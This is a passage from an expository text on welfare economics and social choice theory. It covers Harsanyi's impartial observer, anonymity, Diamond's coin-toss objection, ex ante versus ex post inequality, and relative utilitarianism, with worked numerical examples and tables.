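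This observer treats people alike, and one of Gajdos and Kandil's axioms is a form of anonymity. But unless θ is 0, the ranking is not separable. With θ at 1/2, whoever is worst off gets the weight of 2/3. Then (0.2, 0.75, 0) scores higher than (0.4, 0.4, 0), because both have a minimum of 0 and the first has a higher average. If the third person's utility is 1 instead, the order reverses, with (0.4, 0.4, 1) scoring 0.5 and (0.2, 0.75, 1) scoring 0.425. So without equal chances the ranking is still anonymous, but it can't be written as a sum with one term per type.

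Gajdos and Kandil reject both extremes and recommend a θ strictly between 0 and 1. A fully Rawlsian observer would have to consider certainly being the worst-off person at least as good as not knowing who they will be, which is hard to believe of anyone. But they admit that an intermediate θ has a drawback too. The utility lists (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 0) all have the same minimum and average, so the observer is indifferent among them, although the last is more equal.

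### Choosing the chances of becoming someone

Pattanaik also objected that the original position does not determine a unique ranking even if the chances are equal. Hammond explains that Ann's utility function ranks only lotteries in which the observer is certain to be Ann, and Bob's only those in which the observer is certain to be Bob. We can't use either function to compare a gain for Ann with a gain for Bob, so we can still rescale one without the other.

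Hammond's answer is an "extended original position", in which the observer also ranks gambles with different chances of becoming each person. Suppose the observer would most like to be Ann with a decent income and least like to be Bob without one, and these positions have utilities of 1 and 0. The observer finds being Bob with a decent income as good as a 0.9 chance of the best position and a 0.1 chance of the worst, and being Ann without one as good as a 0.3 chance of the best and a 0.7 chance of the worst. A decent income is therefore worth 0.7 to Ann and 0.9 to Bob. These numbers are on the same scale because the observer has measured both against gambles over identities.

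Making the probabilities a matter of choice does not show that they should be equal. Hammond still thinks moral judgments should come from the position with equal chances, and uses unequal chances only to measure utility. Observers may also disagree about which person they would rather be, and Hammond does not claim to have found a utility function that they must all share.

Nor does this approach guarantee anonymity. With equal chances, the observer in the example scores a profile at

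(1/2)(0.3 + 0.7p_A) + (1/2)(0.9p_B),

where p_A and p_B are Ann's and Bob's chances of a decent income. The profile (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.51 and (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.59, so the observer would rather give the better chance to Bob. The probabilities are equal, but the evaluations are not. Hammond requires equal utilities only for people who are indistinguishable, so someone who wants anonymity between Ann and Bob still has to argue that a decent income would do as much for one of them as for the other.

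## What the common evaluation leaves open: risk and inequality

Anonymity gives every type the same function H, but planners who accept it can still disagree about how bad unequal prospects are. The planner who adds chances and the one who adds their square roots disagree in this way. Planners can also disagree about risk. One might add up the types' average incomes, while another first subtracts the variance of each type's income from its average, so that a type with an uncertain income scores lower than a type with the same average for certain. H combines a planner's views on inequality and risk without separating them.

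### Expected utility within a type

We can separate risk from inequality by looking first at profiles in which every type faces the same lottery. No type has better prospects than another in these profiles, so a planner who compares two such profiles is judging only risk. Wienand and colleagues apply the independence axiom of expected utility theory only to these equal-opportunity profiles. Under this axiom, mixing the same third lottery into two others in equal proportion does not change how the two are ranked.

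The planner who subtracts the variance violates this axiom. With incomes measured in thousands of dollars, a coin toss between $0 and $1,000 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.25. A certain $300 scores 0.3, so the planner prefers it. Now suppose everyone has a 50% chance of getting $1,000 and otherwise faces the original option. The toss becomes a 75% chance of $1,000 and scores 0.75 − 0.1875 = 0.5625. The certain $300 becomes an even chance of $300 or $1,000 and scores 0.65 − 0.1225 = 0.5275, so the planner now prefers the option with the toss.

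If the planner satisfies the axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to the ranking of equal-opportunity profiles, so some expected utility function U represents it. But a society in which everyone faces p scores H(p), so H represents the same ranking. Two functions that put all lotteries in the same order can differ only by an increasing transformation. Therefore

H(p) = φ(U(p))

for some increasing function φ. This U reflects the planner's own attitude to risk, since the axiom concerns the planner's ranking and makes no assumption about how the people in each type choose.

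Wienand and colleagues' Theorem 1 states the result for at least three types of equal size. It scores a profile at

W = φ⁻¹(q_1φ(U(p_1)) + ... + q_nφ(U(p_n))).

The inverse φ⁻¹ converts the total back into units of expected utility without changing the ranking. W is therefore the level of expected utility that would be exactly as good as the actual profile if every type had it.

For example, let φ be the square root, and let two equally large types have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The square roots are about 0.949 and 0.316, their average is 0.632, and squaring this gives 0.4. The planner therefore values this profile the same as one in which both types have 0.4, and would accept a fall in average expected utility from 0.5 to anything above 0.4 to make the types equal.

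The same planner now prefers the equal society to the unequal one, although a utilitarian found the two equally good. In the unequal society, 20% of children have rich parents and a chance of 0.9, while 80% have poor parents and a chance of 0.4. That society is worth about 0.484, compared with 0.5 for the society in which every child has a chance of 0.5.

### Aversion to unequal prospects

The axioms so far also allow φ to curve the other way, which would make the planner prefer unequal prospects. Another axiom in Theorem 1 excludes this. It requires that replacing any two types' lotteries with an even mixture of the two be at least as good as leaving them unchanged. For instance, if one type has a 0.8 chance of a good outcome and the other has 0.6, both get 0.7. The distribution of incomes in the whole population stays the same, so the axiom concerns only inequality between the types.

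If the two types start with expected utilities a and b, the mixture gives each of them (a + b)/2. The axiom therefore requires

φ((a + b)/2) ≥ ½φ(a) + ½φ(b),

which, for a continuous φ, means that φ is concave: it is either straight or bends downwards like the square root.

A concave φ gives priority to the worse-off type, which is consistent with equal weights. If φ is the square root, a small gain for a type at 0.1 counts three times as much as the same gain for a type at 0.9. If the two types swap lotteries, the priority moves to the other type.

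The formula for φ is meaningful only relative to a scale for U. If we add 1 to every utility, the planner's attitude to risk stays the same, but √U now represents a planner who is less averse to inequality. The profile (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1.9, 1.1), which is worth about 1.47, or 0.47 on the old scale. To keep the original ranking, we must replace √U with √(U − 1).

### A stronger independence axiom

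Suppose that in one society A is certain of a good outcome and B has no chance of one, while in another each has a 31.25% chance. In both societies, each type's lottery also has a 36% chance of being replaced by a bad outcome. The expected utilities are then (0.64, 0) in the first society and (0.2, 0.2) in the second. Their square roots sum to 0.8 and about 0.89, so the square-root planner prefers the second. If the replacement is a good outcome instead, the expected utilities are (1, 0.36) and (0.56, 0.56). The square roots now sum to 1.6 and about 1.5, so the planner prefers the first.

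Wienand and colleagues' stronger axiom forbids this reversal. When two mixtures contain the same equal-opportunity profile, replacing it in both with another such profile must not change their ranking. The replacement changes every type's expected utility by the same amount, here an increase of 0.36. So the ranking must stay the same whenever everyone's expected utility rises or falls equally.

Their Theorem 2 shows that φ must then be linear or exponential. With aversion to inequality, the exponential form is

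φ(t) = −e^(−θt), with θ > 0.

Adding k to every type's expected utility multiplies every total by e^(−θk), which leaves the ranking unchanged. A single number θ now describes the planner's aversion to inequality, and θ = 0 stands for the linear case. For two equal types with expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the profile is worth:

| θ | Value of (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
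| 10 | 0.17 |
| Approaching infinity | Approaching 0.10 |

The first value is the utilitarian average, and the last is the maximin value, the expected utility of the worst-off type. For small θ, the value is approximately the mean minus θ/2 times the variance of the types' expected utilities. With θ = 1, this gives 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.42, which matches the exact value to two decimal places.

If θ is positive, two further axioms imply that utility must be the logarithm of income. The first requires that higher incomes be better in an equal-opportunity society. The second requires that multiplying all incomes by the same number, as when we convert dollars to euros, leave the ranking unchanged. Doubling all incomes adds the same amount to every logarithm, which doesn't affect the exponential planner's ranking. If utility were the square root of income, doubling incomes would widen the gaps between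 the types' expected utilities and could change the ranking.

The choice of θ can change how real cohorts rank. Wienand and colleagues use US survey data to compare people born in the 1950s and the 1960s. A 10% higher parental income was associated with an income about 2.6% higher in the 1950s cohort and about 3.8% higher in the 1960s cohort. The two cohorts have almost the same average expected utility. A planner with a low θ ranks the 1960s cohort higher, but one with a high θ ranks the 1950s cohort higher because its members' prospects depended less on their parents.

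If one society ranks at least as high as another for every θ, it also does so for a much wider class of transformations, including the square root and the logarithm. But such agreement across θ is rare in the US data.

### Independence for all profiles

A planner might instead apply independence to every mixture of profiles, whether or not the types have equal prospects. This rules out the square-root planner, who prefers a coin toss between two equally good profiles to either of them. Independence now holds only if φ of an average equals the average of φ, so φ must be a straight line. The planner then follows the utilitarian rule of adding up expected utilities.

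Each extension of independence therefore leaves fewer possibilities for φ:

| What independence covers | What φ can be |
|---|---|
| Mixtures of equal-opportunity profiles | Any increasing function |
| Also replacing one equal-opportunity profile with another inside any two mixtures | Linear or exponential |
| All mixtures of profiles | Linear |

An argument for utilitarianism therefore has to defend independence where prospects are unequal, and this is where Peter Diamond attacked it in 1967.

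### Diamond's coin toss

Ann and Bob both want a prize they can't share. A planner can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin for it. If getting the prize has utility 1 and missing out has utility 0, the expected utilities are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). A utilitarian finds the options equally good, since the average is 0.5 either way. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. The square-root planner agrees, valuing the gift at 0.25 and the toss at 0.5.

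Harsanyi answered in 1975 that the toss is unnecessary. He doubted that randomizing makes an allocation fairer, but argued that even if it does, "the great lottery of (pre-)life" has already given everyone an equal chance of being Ann. This reply works only if an imaginary chance of having been someone else is as good as a real chance of getting the prize. Bob could reasonably deny that it is, since he never had any chance of winning in his actual life.

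Peter Hammond raised a different problem, about consistency over time. Once the coin has landed in Ann's favour, the planner again faces a choice between giving her the prize and tossing a coin. If a toss was better before, it seems to be better now, and the planner will never hand over the prize. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied in 1992 that the decision can depend on the past. Bob has already had his chance, so there is no reason to toss again. This is a natural view of a fair lottery, but it means that the planner has to consider more than the remaining possibilities.

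### Accidents of birth and life chances

Grant and colleagues formulate the dispute with their impartial observer, who faces an identity lottery, with a probability z_i of being person i, and a separate social lottery. They make three main assumptions:

- An observer who is certain to be Ann ranks social lotteries as Ann does.
- Each individual's preferences over social lotteries satisfy independence.
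- The observer's preferences satisfy independence for mixtures of identity lotteries.

They also assume that interests conflict: whenever someone prefers one social lottery to another, somebody else has the opposite preference. The observer then ranks prospects by

z_1φ_1(U_1(ℓ)) + ... + z_nφ_n(U_n(ℓ)),

where ℓ is the social lottery and U_i is person i's expected utility.

The third assumption makes the observer average over identities. The term for Ann must rank social lotteries as Ann does. Her expected utility also ranks them this way, so the term is an increasing function of her expected utility. The same argument gave H = φ(U), but here it applies to one person at a time, so each person has a separate φ_i. The same results hold if each person can face a different lottery.

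#### Who should face a risk

The functions φ_i allow for differences in how people feel about risk. Suppose the prize is divisible, and the observer finds being Ann with any share as good as being Bob with the same share. Ann finds a 50% chance of the whole prize as good as half of it for certain, but Bob finds that chance only as good as a third of the prize for certain. The observer would then rather face the gamble as Ann. If the observer assigns each share a value equal to its size, the gamble is worth 1/2 as Ann and 1/3 as Bob.

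No common φ can represent this observer. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of the whole prize at 1 for both people, the gamble has expected utility 0.5 for each of them, so a common φ would give it the same value for both. Grant and colleagues prove that everyone can have the same φ exactly when the observer does not mind who faces "similar risks", which are gambles with the same probabilities whose possible results the observer finds equally good for the two people.

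The example also shows why anonymity for lotteries requires more than anonymity for final outcomes. The observer is indifferent to swapping Ann's and Bob's shares when those shares are certain. But if one of them must face the gamble while the other gets nothing, the observer prefers that Ann face the gamble.

#### Which kind of chance counts

The observer can have an even chance of the indivisible prize in two ways. In the first, a life chance, the observer is certain to be Ann, and a coin decides whether Ann or Bob gets the prize. In the second, an accident of birth, Ann is certain to get the prize, and the observer has an even chance of being Ann or Bob. If φ is the square root, the life chance is worth φ(0.5), or about 0.71, while the accident of birth is worth ½φ(1) + ½φ(0) = 0.5. If φ is linear, both are worth 0.5.

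In general, the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth exactly when every φ_i is concave, and is indifferent exactly when every φ_i is linear. In the linear case the observer is a utilitarian, and the assumption that individuals satisfy independence is unnecessary because it follows from the others. Harsanyi's reply to Diamond treats the two kinds of chance alike. Given the other assumptions, this already makes the observer a utilitarian, so the reply is not an additional defence of utilitarianism.

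An observer could also prefer accidents of birth to life chances. Suppose that everyone feels about risk as Bob does and the observer still values each share at its size. A life chance of the whole prize is then worth 1/3, but an even chance of being someone who has all of it or someone who has none is worth 1/2. This observer would rather settle people's fates at birth than make them live with the uncertainty. Respecting people's dislike of risk can therefore conflict with Diamond's concern for fairness.

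Harsanyi's own independence axiom covers mixtures of identity lotteries. It also covers mixtures of social lotteries, which rules out caring who faces similar risks, and comparisons in which one prospect mixes identities while the other mixes social outcomes, which rules out preferring one kind of chance to the other. Someone can therefore accept that individuals should maximize expected utility, and that the observer should do so when uncertain about identity, without becoming a utilitarian.

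### Inequality after the coin has landed

A concave φ answers Diamond's objection, but it measures inequality before anyone knows the result. After a fair toss for a single prize, one person has the prize and the other has nothing. *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2006) compares this toss with one that decides whether both people win or both lose. Each person has a 50% chance of winning in either case, but the second toss always leaves them equal.

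The table adds a compromise that gives each person a utility of 0.5 for certain. The last two columns apply square roots, the first to people's expected utilities and the second to their utilities after the toss.

| Policy | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Value from chances | Value from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss for one prize | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
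| Both win or both lose | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compromise | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A planner who uses only conditional lotteries cannot distinguish the second policy from the third. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of winning under both policies, so the two policies have the same profile. The profile doesn't record whether Ann and Bob win together, so no choice of H can take this into account.

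To take account of it, we reverse the order of the calculation. For each possible result x, we find the equal level of utility that would be as good as the actual distribution, and then we average these levels over the results. With equal weights, the level for x is

φ⁻¹((1/n)[φ(U_1(x)) + ... + φ(U_n(x))]).

A coin toss for one prize always ends with utilities of 1 and 0. That distribution is worth 0.25, so the toss is too. Grant and colleagues derive this formula for the impartial observer in their companion paper. They assume independence for identity lotteries only when the social outcome is certain, but they apply independence for social lotteries directly to the observer. They also require that no one is better off than someone else in every outcome, a condition they say fails for readers who would always rather be Tigger than Eeyore.

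In this formula too, φ is concave exactly when the observer prefers life chances to accidents of birth. An observer with this preference is therefore averse to unequal chances under one set of axioms and to unequal results under the other.

### Fleurbaey's answer to Diamond

Under the results formula, a coin toss for one prize is no better than giving it to Ann, so Diamond's objection applies again. Fleurbaey responds by imagining a device that already has the winner's name on it. If we read "Ann", the situation is the same as giving her the prize, and if we read "Bob", an impartial planner should find it equally good. The planner's judgment doesn't depend on the name, so it should stay the same if the name is hidden. Fleurbaey argues that a coin toss is like the device with the name hidden, because one person will win, the other will lose, and an impartial planner doesn't need to know which.

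This leads to what Fleurbaey calls the omniscience principle. If two distributions of utility are equally good under certainty, replacing one with the other in a single state of the world must not change how good a policy is. The planner can therefore replace the distribution in each state with an equally good one in which everyone has the same utility. Everyone then faces the same risk, so the planner can use expected utility without any conflict between people's chances and the final results.

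Fleurbaey attributes much of the appeal of Diamond's example to its missing details. A coin toss is clearly better than giving Ann the prize because she is the niece of the king's butler, but if an earlier toss selected her, it is much less clear that another would be an improvement. Fleurbaey also allows that hope and fear affect people's lives while they wait, and a planner can include these feelings in people's utilities. But neither point addresses the view that a real chance is valuable even if it affects nobody's feelings.

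The results formula also conflicts with the Pareto principle for expected utilities. Suppose the compromise gives each person 0.45 instead of 0.5. Ann and Bob both prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each of them, but the planner values it at 0.25 and chooses the compromise. Fleurbaey rejects the Pareto principle in such cases, arguing that an omniscient observer would know that one of the two is wrong to want the toss.

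That argument seems too quick. Ann knows all that the planner knows, which is that one person will lose, and her estimate of a 50% chance is correct, so her preference for the toss doesn't rest on a mistake. A planner who overrules her has to claim that the resulting inequality outweighs what both people want, and the appeal to omniscience doesn't establish this.

### When both kinds of equality are at stake

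Public programmes with limited places raise the same issue. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) considers a planner who can offer an additional option to only a fraction of a population and cannot tell its members apart. Selecting people at random treats them equally before the draw, but not after it, unless everyone or no one gets the offer.

Equal chances can also make the total result less predictable. If Bob is certain to die and Ann is certain to live, there will be exactly one death. If each has an independent 50% risk, there is a 25% chance of no deaths and a 25% chance of two. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) proves that, when risks are independent, narrowing the gap between two people's risks while keeping their sum fixed makes the number of deaths riskier. A planner who especially wants to avoid many deaths at once may therefore object to equalizing risks. In this example,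 though, equalizing raises the value under both formulas in the table, from 0.25 to 0.5 on the chances formula and from 0.25 to 0.375 on the results formula.

A planner might hope to satisfy the axioms behind both formulas. With two people, this is possible without being a utilitarian. Give the winner of a prize utility 1 and the loser −1, and let φ cube these numbers. If d is Ann's chance of the prize minus Bob's, the observer's score is

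z_A d³ + z_B(−d)³ = (z_A − z_B)d³.

For any fixed d, the observer averages over identities. Taking the cube root of the score keeps the ranking the same and makes the score linear in d, so the observer also satisfies independence for social lotteries. But the observer isn't a utilitarian, because being Ann for certain when she has a 75% chance of the prize scores 0.125, while a 75% chance of being Ann when she is certain to get the prize scores 0.5. This example depends on the symmetry between the two people. Grant and colleagues show that with at least three people, and enough variety in their preferences, only utilitarians satisfy both sets of axioms.

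Elchanan Ben Porath and colleagues suggested in 1997 that a planner could combine a score for chances with a score for results. Averaging the two columns of the table gives 0.25 for the gift to Ann, 0.375 for the toss for one prize and 0.5 for the toss in which both win or both lose, an order many people find intuitive. But the planner still prefers a compromise worth 0.45 to a toss that both Ann and Bob would choose, which violates the Pareto principle for expected utilities. The planner also still ranks a toss between two equally good gifts above either gift, which violates independence for society.

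## When people have different utility functions

In Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, society ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The lotteries are over whole states of society, such as "the town builds a pool", and everyone faces the same one. Swapping Ann's lottery with Bob's therefore changes nothing, so anonymity for lotteries has no effect on the weights, though an impartial planner might set them equal.

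The effect of equal weights depends on the units of utility. Suppose Ann's utility is 1 from option x and 0 from option y, while Bob's is 0 from x and 0.8 from y. With equal weights, the sum is 1 for x and 0.8 for y, so the planner picks x. Doubling Bob's utilities doesn't change his preference for y or how he ranks lotteries between x and y, but it raises the sum for y to 1.6, so the planner picks y, still using equal weights.

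Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine which sum of their utilities is right. An impartial observer who ranks gambles over being Ann or being Bob could put their utilities on one scale. Society in the aggregation theorem doesn't rank such gambles, so a common scale has to come from somewhere else.

Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, rejects two shortcuts to equal weights. One is to require society's utility to be a symmetric function of Ann's and Bob's. But if we double Bob's numbers, a ranking by Ann's utility plus Bob's becomes a ranking by Ann's plus half of Bob's, so any symmetry depends only on the units we chose. The other is to rescale people's utilities until the weights match. This needs an axiom saying that such rescaling leaves the social ranking unchanged, and we can't state that axiom while we consider only one fixed list of utility functions.

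### The Sen–Weymark objection

Amartya Sen thought there was a more basic problem than how to weight people's utilities. Classical utilitarians such as Bentham and Edgeworth wanted to add up people's welfare, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities describe how people choose between gambles. Sen saw no reason to assume that these utilities also measure welfare.

Suppose we could measure welfare on a scale from 0 to 100, and everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Everyone prefers a guaranteed 36, with utility 6, to a coin toss between 0 and 100, with expected utility 5. One two-person society has welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another has 36 and 36. A classical utilitarian prefers the first, by 100 to 72. A planner who adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities prefers the second, by 12 to 10. Harsanyi's theorem can lead to this planner's ranking,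 and Sen objected to calling that utilitarianism.

John Weymark also pointed out that any increasing function of expected utility represents the same preferences. If we used the square of each person's expected utility instead, society's formula would become a sum of square roots. The formula is a plain weighted sum only because we chose to represent preferences by expected utility itself, a choice Weymark called "arbitrary".

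Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by explicitly introducing a classical utilitarian observer, who ranks riskless options by total welfare. Each person's welfare and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility need only rank these options in the same order. The crucial assumption is that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying expected utility theory and Pareto indifference, the same conditions Harsanyi imposes on society.

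The square-root example shows how much this assumption requires. The classical utilitarian finds welfare levels of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50) equally good. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also be a weighted sum of people's square roots. On that ranking, (100, 0) scores 10 times Ann's weight and (0, 100) scores 10 times Bob's, so the weights must be equal. If each weight is a, the first two societies score 10a and (50, 50) scores about 14.1a, so all three can't be equally good when a is positive.

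In general, some function of total welfare has to equal a sum of separate functions of each person's welfare:

F(z_1 + z_2) = F_1(z_1) + F_2(z_2).

The only continuous solutions are straight lines with a common slope. Each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility therefore equals their welfare, apart from the choice of unit and zero point, so any society that meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of expected welfare.

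This answers Sen, but the assumption restricts the people in society as well as the observer, because it implies that everyone ranks gambles by their own expected welfare. If people are more cautious than that, as in the example, a utilitarian can't satisfy all the conditions. A utilitarian who maximizes expected total welfare would impose a coin toss between 0 and 100 on Ann and Bob when both would rather have a certain 36. Fleurbaey and Mongin allow that a critic may reject the assumption because the Pareto principle or expected utility theory is unappealing under risk. A utilitarian who believes that people are cautious about their welfare has this kind of reason to reject it.

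The observer provides the common scale by treating the welfare numbers as comparable from the start. The weights still need not be equal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

### Swapping utility functions

Even if Ann and Bob have no lotteries to swap, they may be able to swap utility functions. This requires a rule that covers many possible lists of utility functions. Mongin considers a *social welfare functional*, which assigns a social ranking to every such list. Under anonymity, the social ranking stays the same if Ann and Bob exchange utility functions.

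Harsanyi's theorem applies to one list at a time, so on its own it would let the weights change with people's preferences. A planner might, for example, give Bob less weight whenever he prefers boxing to opera. Mongin prevents this by adding a version of Kenneth Arrow's *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which society's ranking of two options may depend only on people's utilities from those options. He also keeps Pareto indifference and expected utility theory for society, and assumes that the options do not all lie on a single line of lotteries between two extremes.

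Under these conditions, the names of the options don't affect how they are ranked. Suppose that in one list of utility functions, x gives Ann and Bob utilities of (1, 0) and y gives them (0, 0.8). In a second list, w gives (1, 0) and y again gives (0, 0.8). We can construct a third list in which x and w both give (1, 0) and y gives (0, 0.8). By Pareto indifference, x and w are equally good in the third list, so they compare in the same way with y. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, x compares with y in the first list as it does in the third, and w compares with y in the second list as it does in the third. So x compares with y in the first list exactly as w does in the second.

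The planner therefore ranks lists of utility numbers, and this ranking inherits the independence axiom of expected utility theory. So the planner must rank the lists by a weighted sum of the numbers, with the same weights whatever people's utility functions are.

Anonymity now makes the weights equal. Suppose Ann gets utility 1 from x and 0 from y, while Bob gets 0 from x and 1 from y. Then x scores a_1 and y scores a_2. After they swap utility functions, x scores a_2 and y scores a_1. If a_1 were larger than a_2, the planner would prefer x before the swap and y after it, which anonymity forbids.

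Anonymity can also replace continuity in this result if we assume the full Pareto principle. Without anonymity or continuity, society could follow Ann's preferences and consult Bob's only when she is indifferent. This rule satisfies all the other conditions, but it violates anonymity because the social ranking can change if Ann and Bob exchange utility functions.

Here the utility functions are already on a common scale. Although (0, 0.8) and (0, 1.6) represent the same preferences for Bob, the rule treats them as different information and can choose x in one case and y in the other. Mongin shows that if multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number must never affect the social ranking, the other conditions, with the full Pareto principle, allow only dictatorships. This is because if Ann and Bob both have positive weight, multiplying Bob's utilities by a large enough number reverses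 some choice on which they disagree.

He also proves that, once only utility numbers matter, the independence axiom for society is equivalent to comparing gains and losses between people. Society's ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number or add a separate constant for each person, but it may change if we multiply only Bob's utilities. So anyone who accepts these axioms accepts that Ann's gain can be larger or smaller than Bob's loss. John Broome attributed this commitment to completeness, because a planner who can rank every pair of options must be able to weigh Ann's gain against Bob's loss. Mongin thinks it comes from several assumptions, including that the planner uses information about people's utility functions and not just their preferences.

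A reader who regards Ann's and Bob's preferences as facts may see little point in imagining them exchanged. D'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* keeps the preferences fixed and varies only the utility functions that represent them. Its anonymity axiom applies to the resulting numbers, so utilities of 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob are as good as 1 for Ann and 3 for Bob. Together with a Pareto condition and the independence axiom, anonymity gives the plain sum of utilities. If continuity replaces anonymity, the result is a weighted sum.

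They need a more varied set of options than x and y, but their approach shows clearly how the scale matters. Bob's original utilities and the doubled ones represent the same preferences, yet the planner may reach opposite decisions depending on the version. Whoever supplies the utility functions must therefore know more about Bob than his preferences.

### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

Another approach is to give each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best option a utility of 1, and then add everyone's utilities. This rule, *relative utilitarianism*, goes back to work by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens in the late 1990s. If x and y are the only options, Bob's original utilities and the doubled ones both become (0, 1), and the two options tie either way.

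In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the rule without exchanging anyone's preferences. They use probabilities to measure how strongly Ann prefers one lottery to another. If Ann finds lottery p as good as a 0.7 chance of her best option, with her worst option otherwise, and finds q as good as a 0.4 chance, her strength of preference for p over q is 0.3. Their impartiality axiom requires society to be indifferent between p and q when Ann prefers p, Bob prefers q just as strongly, and everyone else is indifferent.

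By Harsanyi's theorem, society already ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the scaled utilities. If Ann gains 0.3 and Bob loses 0.3, society's indifference means that

0.3a_1 − 0.3a_2 = 0,

so the weights are equal. To make sure that such a conflict exists for any two people, Karni and Weymark assume that each person cares about the difference between some two lotteries that leave everyone else indifferent. Take one such pair for Ann and one for Bob. If Ann's strength of preference is larger, reduce it by mixing her two lotteries until it matches Bob's. Combining the pairs by a coin toss, with the two people's preferences pointing in opposite directions, produces the required conflict.

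The new proof shows that equal weights don't require an axiom connecting different lists of preferences, although Mongin and d'Aspremont wrote in 1998 that they appeared to. But it replaces the exchange of preferences with a judgment about their strength, as Karni and Weymark acknowledge. They assume on ethical grounds that these probabilities measure the gains and losses that matter, and follow Lionel Robbins in treating people as if they had equal capacities for satisfaction, whether or not they do. The common scale is the distance between each person's best and worst options.

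In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) infer each person's weight from the planner's choices. Suppose the planner is indifferent about a policy that raises Ann's chance of getting her best option rather than her worst by 0.1, lowers Bob's by 0.2, and leaves everyone else indifferent. If each person's utility runs from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, Ann counts twice as much as Bob. Börgers and Choo use three axioms to specify how this rate of exchange may vary as people's preferences change.

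Under the first axiom, separability, the rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. This rules out giving Ann extra weight because her tastes are unusual. Under the second, invariance, the rate must not change when Ann changes her mind about how good an option is, as long as it stays between two others in her ranking and everyone else is indifferent among all three. A planner who scaled each person's utilities by their average distance from the mean would violate invariance, because moving the middle option would change Ann's scale. If people can have sufficiently varied preferences, these two axioms and the Pareto principle imply that each person's utility, scaled from 0 to 1, gets a fixed weight.

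The third axiom, anonymity, raises a version of the original difficulty. Börgers and Choo give each person a separate set of possible preferences, because their method requires that Ann and Bob never have identical preferences. Ann and Bob can therefore never swap preferences exactly, so the axiom instead requires the rates of exchange to approach the swapped rates as people's preferences approach the swapped preferences. This is enough to make the weights equal.

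The result applies when there are at least three people. Börgers and Choo can construct a suitable collection of preferences only when there are more than six times as many options as people, and they leave open whether a natural version exists for all possible preferences. They present the axioms as a description of how a planner might behave and do not claim that a planner ought to behave this way.

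Scaling by best and worst options has a cost that Karni and Weymark acknowledge. Add an option z to the original example, with a utility of 0 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Everyone's utilities now run from 0 to 1, and x beats y by 1 to 0.8. Then suppose that a fourth option w becomes possible. Bob likes it no better than x, but Ann likes it so much that x is only as good for her as an even chance of w or y. Her utility from x falls to 0.5, and y now beats x by 0.8 to 0.5:

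| Option | Before w: Ann + Bob | After w: Ann + Bob |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |
| y | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| z | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| w | not available | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Ann's interest in x now counts for half as much only because there is now something she wants more, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

### Which options set the scale

Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of relative utilitarianism, which differ in the set of options they search for each person's best and worst option. One uses only the menu, meaning the options society can currently choose. The other uses every possible option, including those not available now.

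Both versions assume expected utility theory for society, the Pareto principle and anonymity in the sense of exchanging preferences. Arrow's framework also requires that options outside the menu are irrelevant and that removing options from the menu never changes how the rest rank. No rule satisfies all of these conditions, so Peitler and Schlag weaken one of the last two. The weaker condition applies only to *comparable* options. An option is comparable if each person finds it as good as some lottery over the remaining options, and the lottery can differ between people. So nobody finds a comparable option better than their best remaining option or worse than their worst.

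If the ranking must stay the same when only comparable options are removed, the menu determines the scale. If society must ignore only comparable options outside the menu, all possible options determine the scale. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, and both fail with fewer than 2n + 1.

The proof uses a menu that contains, for each person, an option that is best for them and worst for everyone else. Suppose Ann's favourite is a swimming pool and Bob's is a library. If they exchange preferences, that is the same as exchanging the names of the two options. Under anonymity, exchanging preferences doesn't change the ranking. Anonymity alone doesn't imply a tie, because a planner could always prefer the pool to the library, whoever wants the pool. But the other axioms imply that the options' names don't matter in such a menu, so the two favourites must tie. On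 the scale from 0 to 1, Ann's favourite scores exactly her weight and Bob's scores his, so the weights are equal. We can then add these options to other menus, or remove them, without affecting the ranking of the rest.

The choice between the two versions can decide whether someone lives or dies. In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from David Pearce, four children each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If each child's utility is set to 1 for the better of x and y and 0 for the worse, total utility is 4 under x and 1 under y, so the planner chooses x and the fifth child dies.

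If the scale also includes possible options in which one of the other children dies instead, losing a toy becomes tiny compared with losing a life. If losing a toy lowers the utility of each of the four children by 0.001, and the cured child's utility is close to 1, then x scores 4 and y scores almost 5. Peitler and Schlag use the example to show that options outside the menu can provide important context. It is also a strong objection to their own menu version, which leaves out that context. But a planner who uses all possible options has to decide what counts as possible, and adding a dreadful option for one person makes that person's other losses smaller on the scale.

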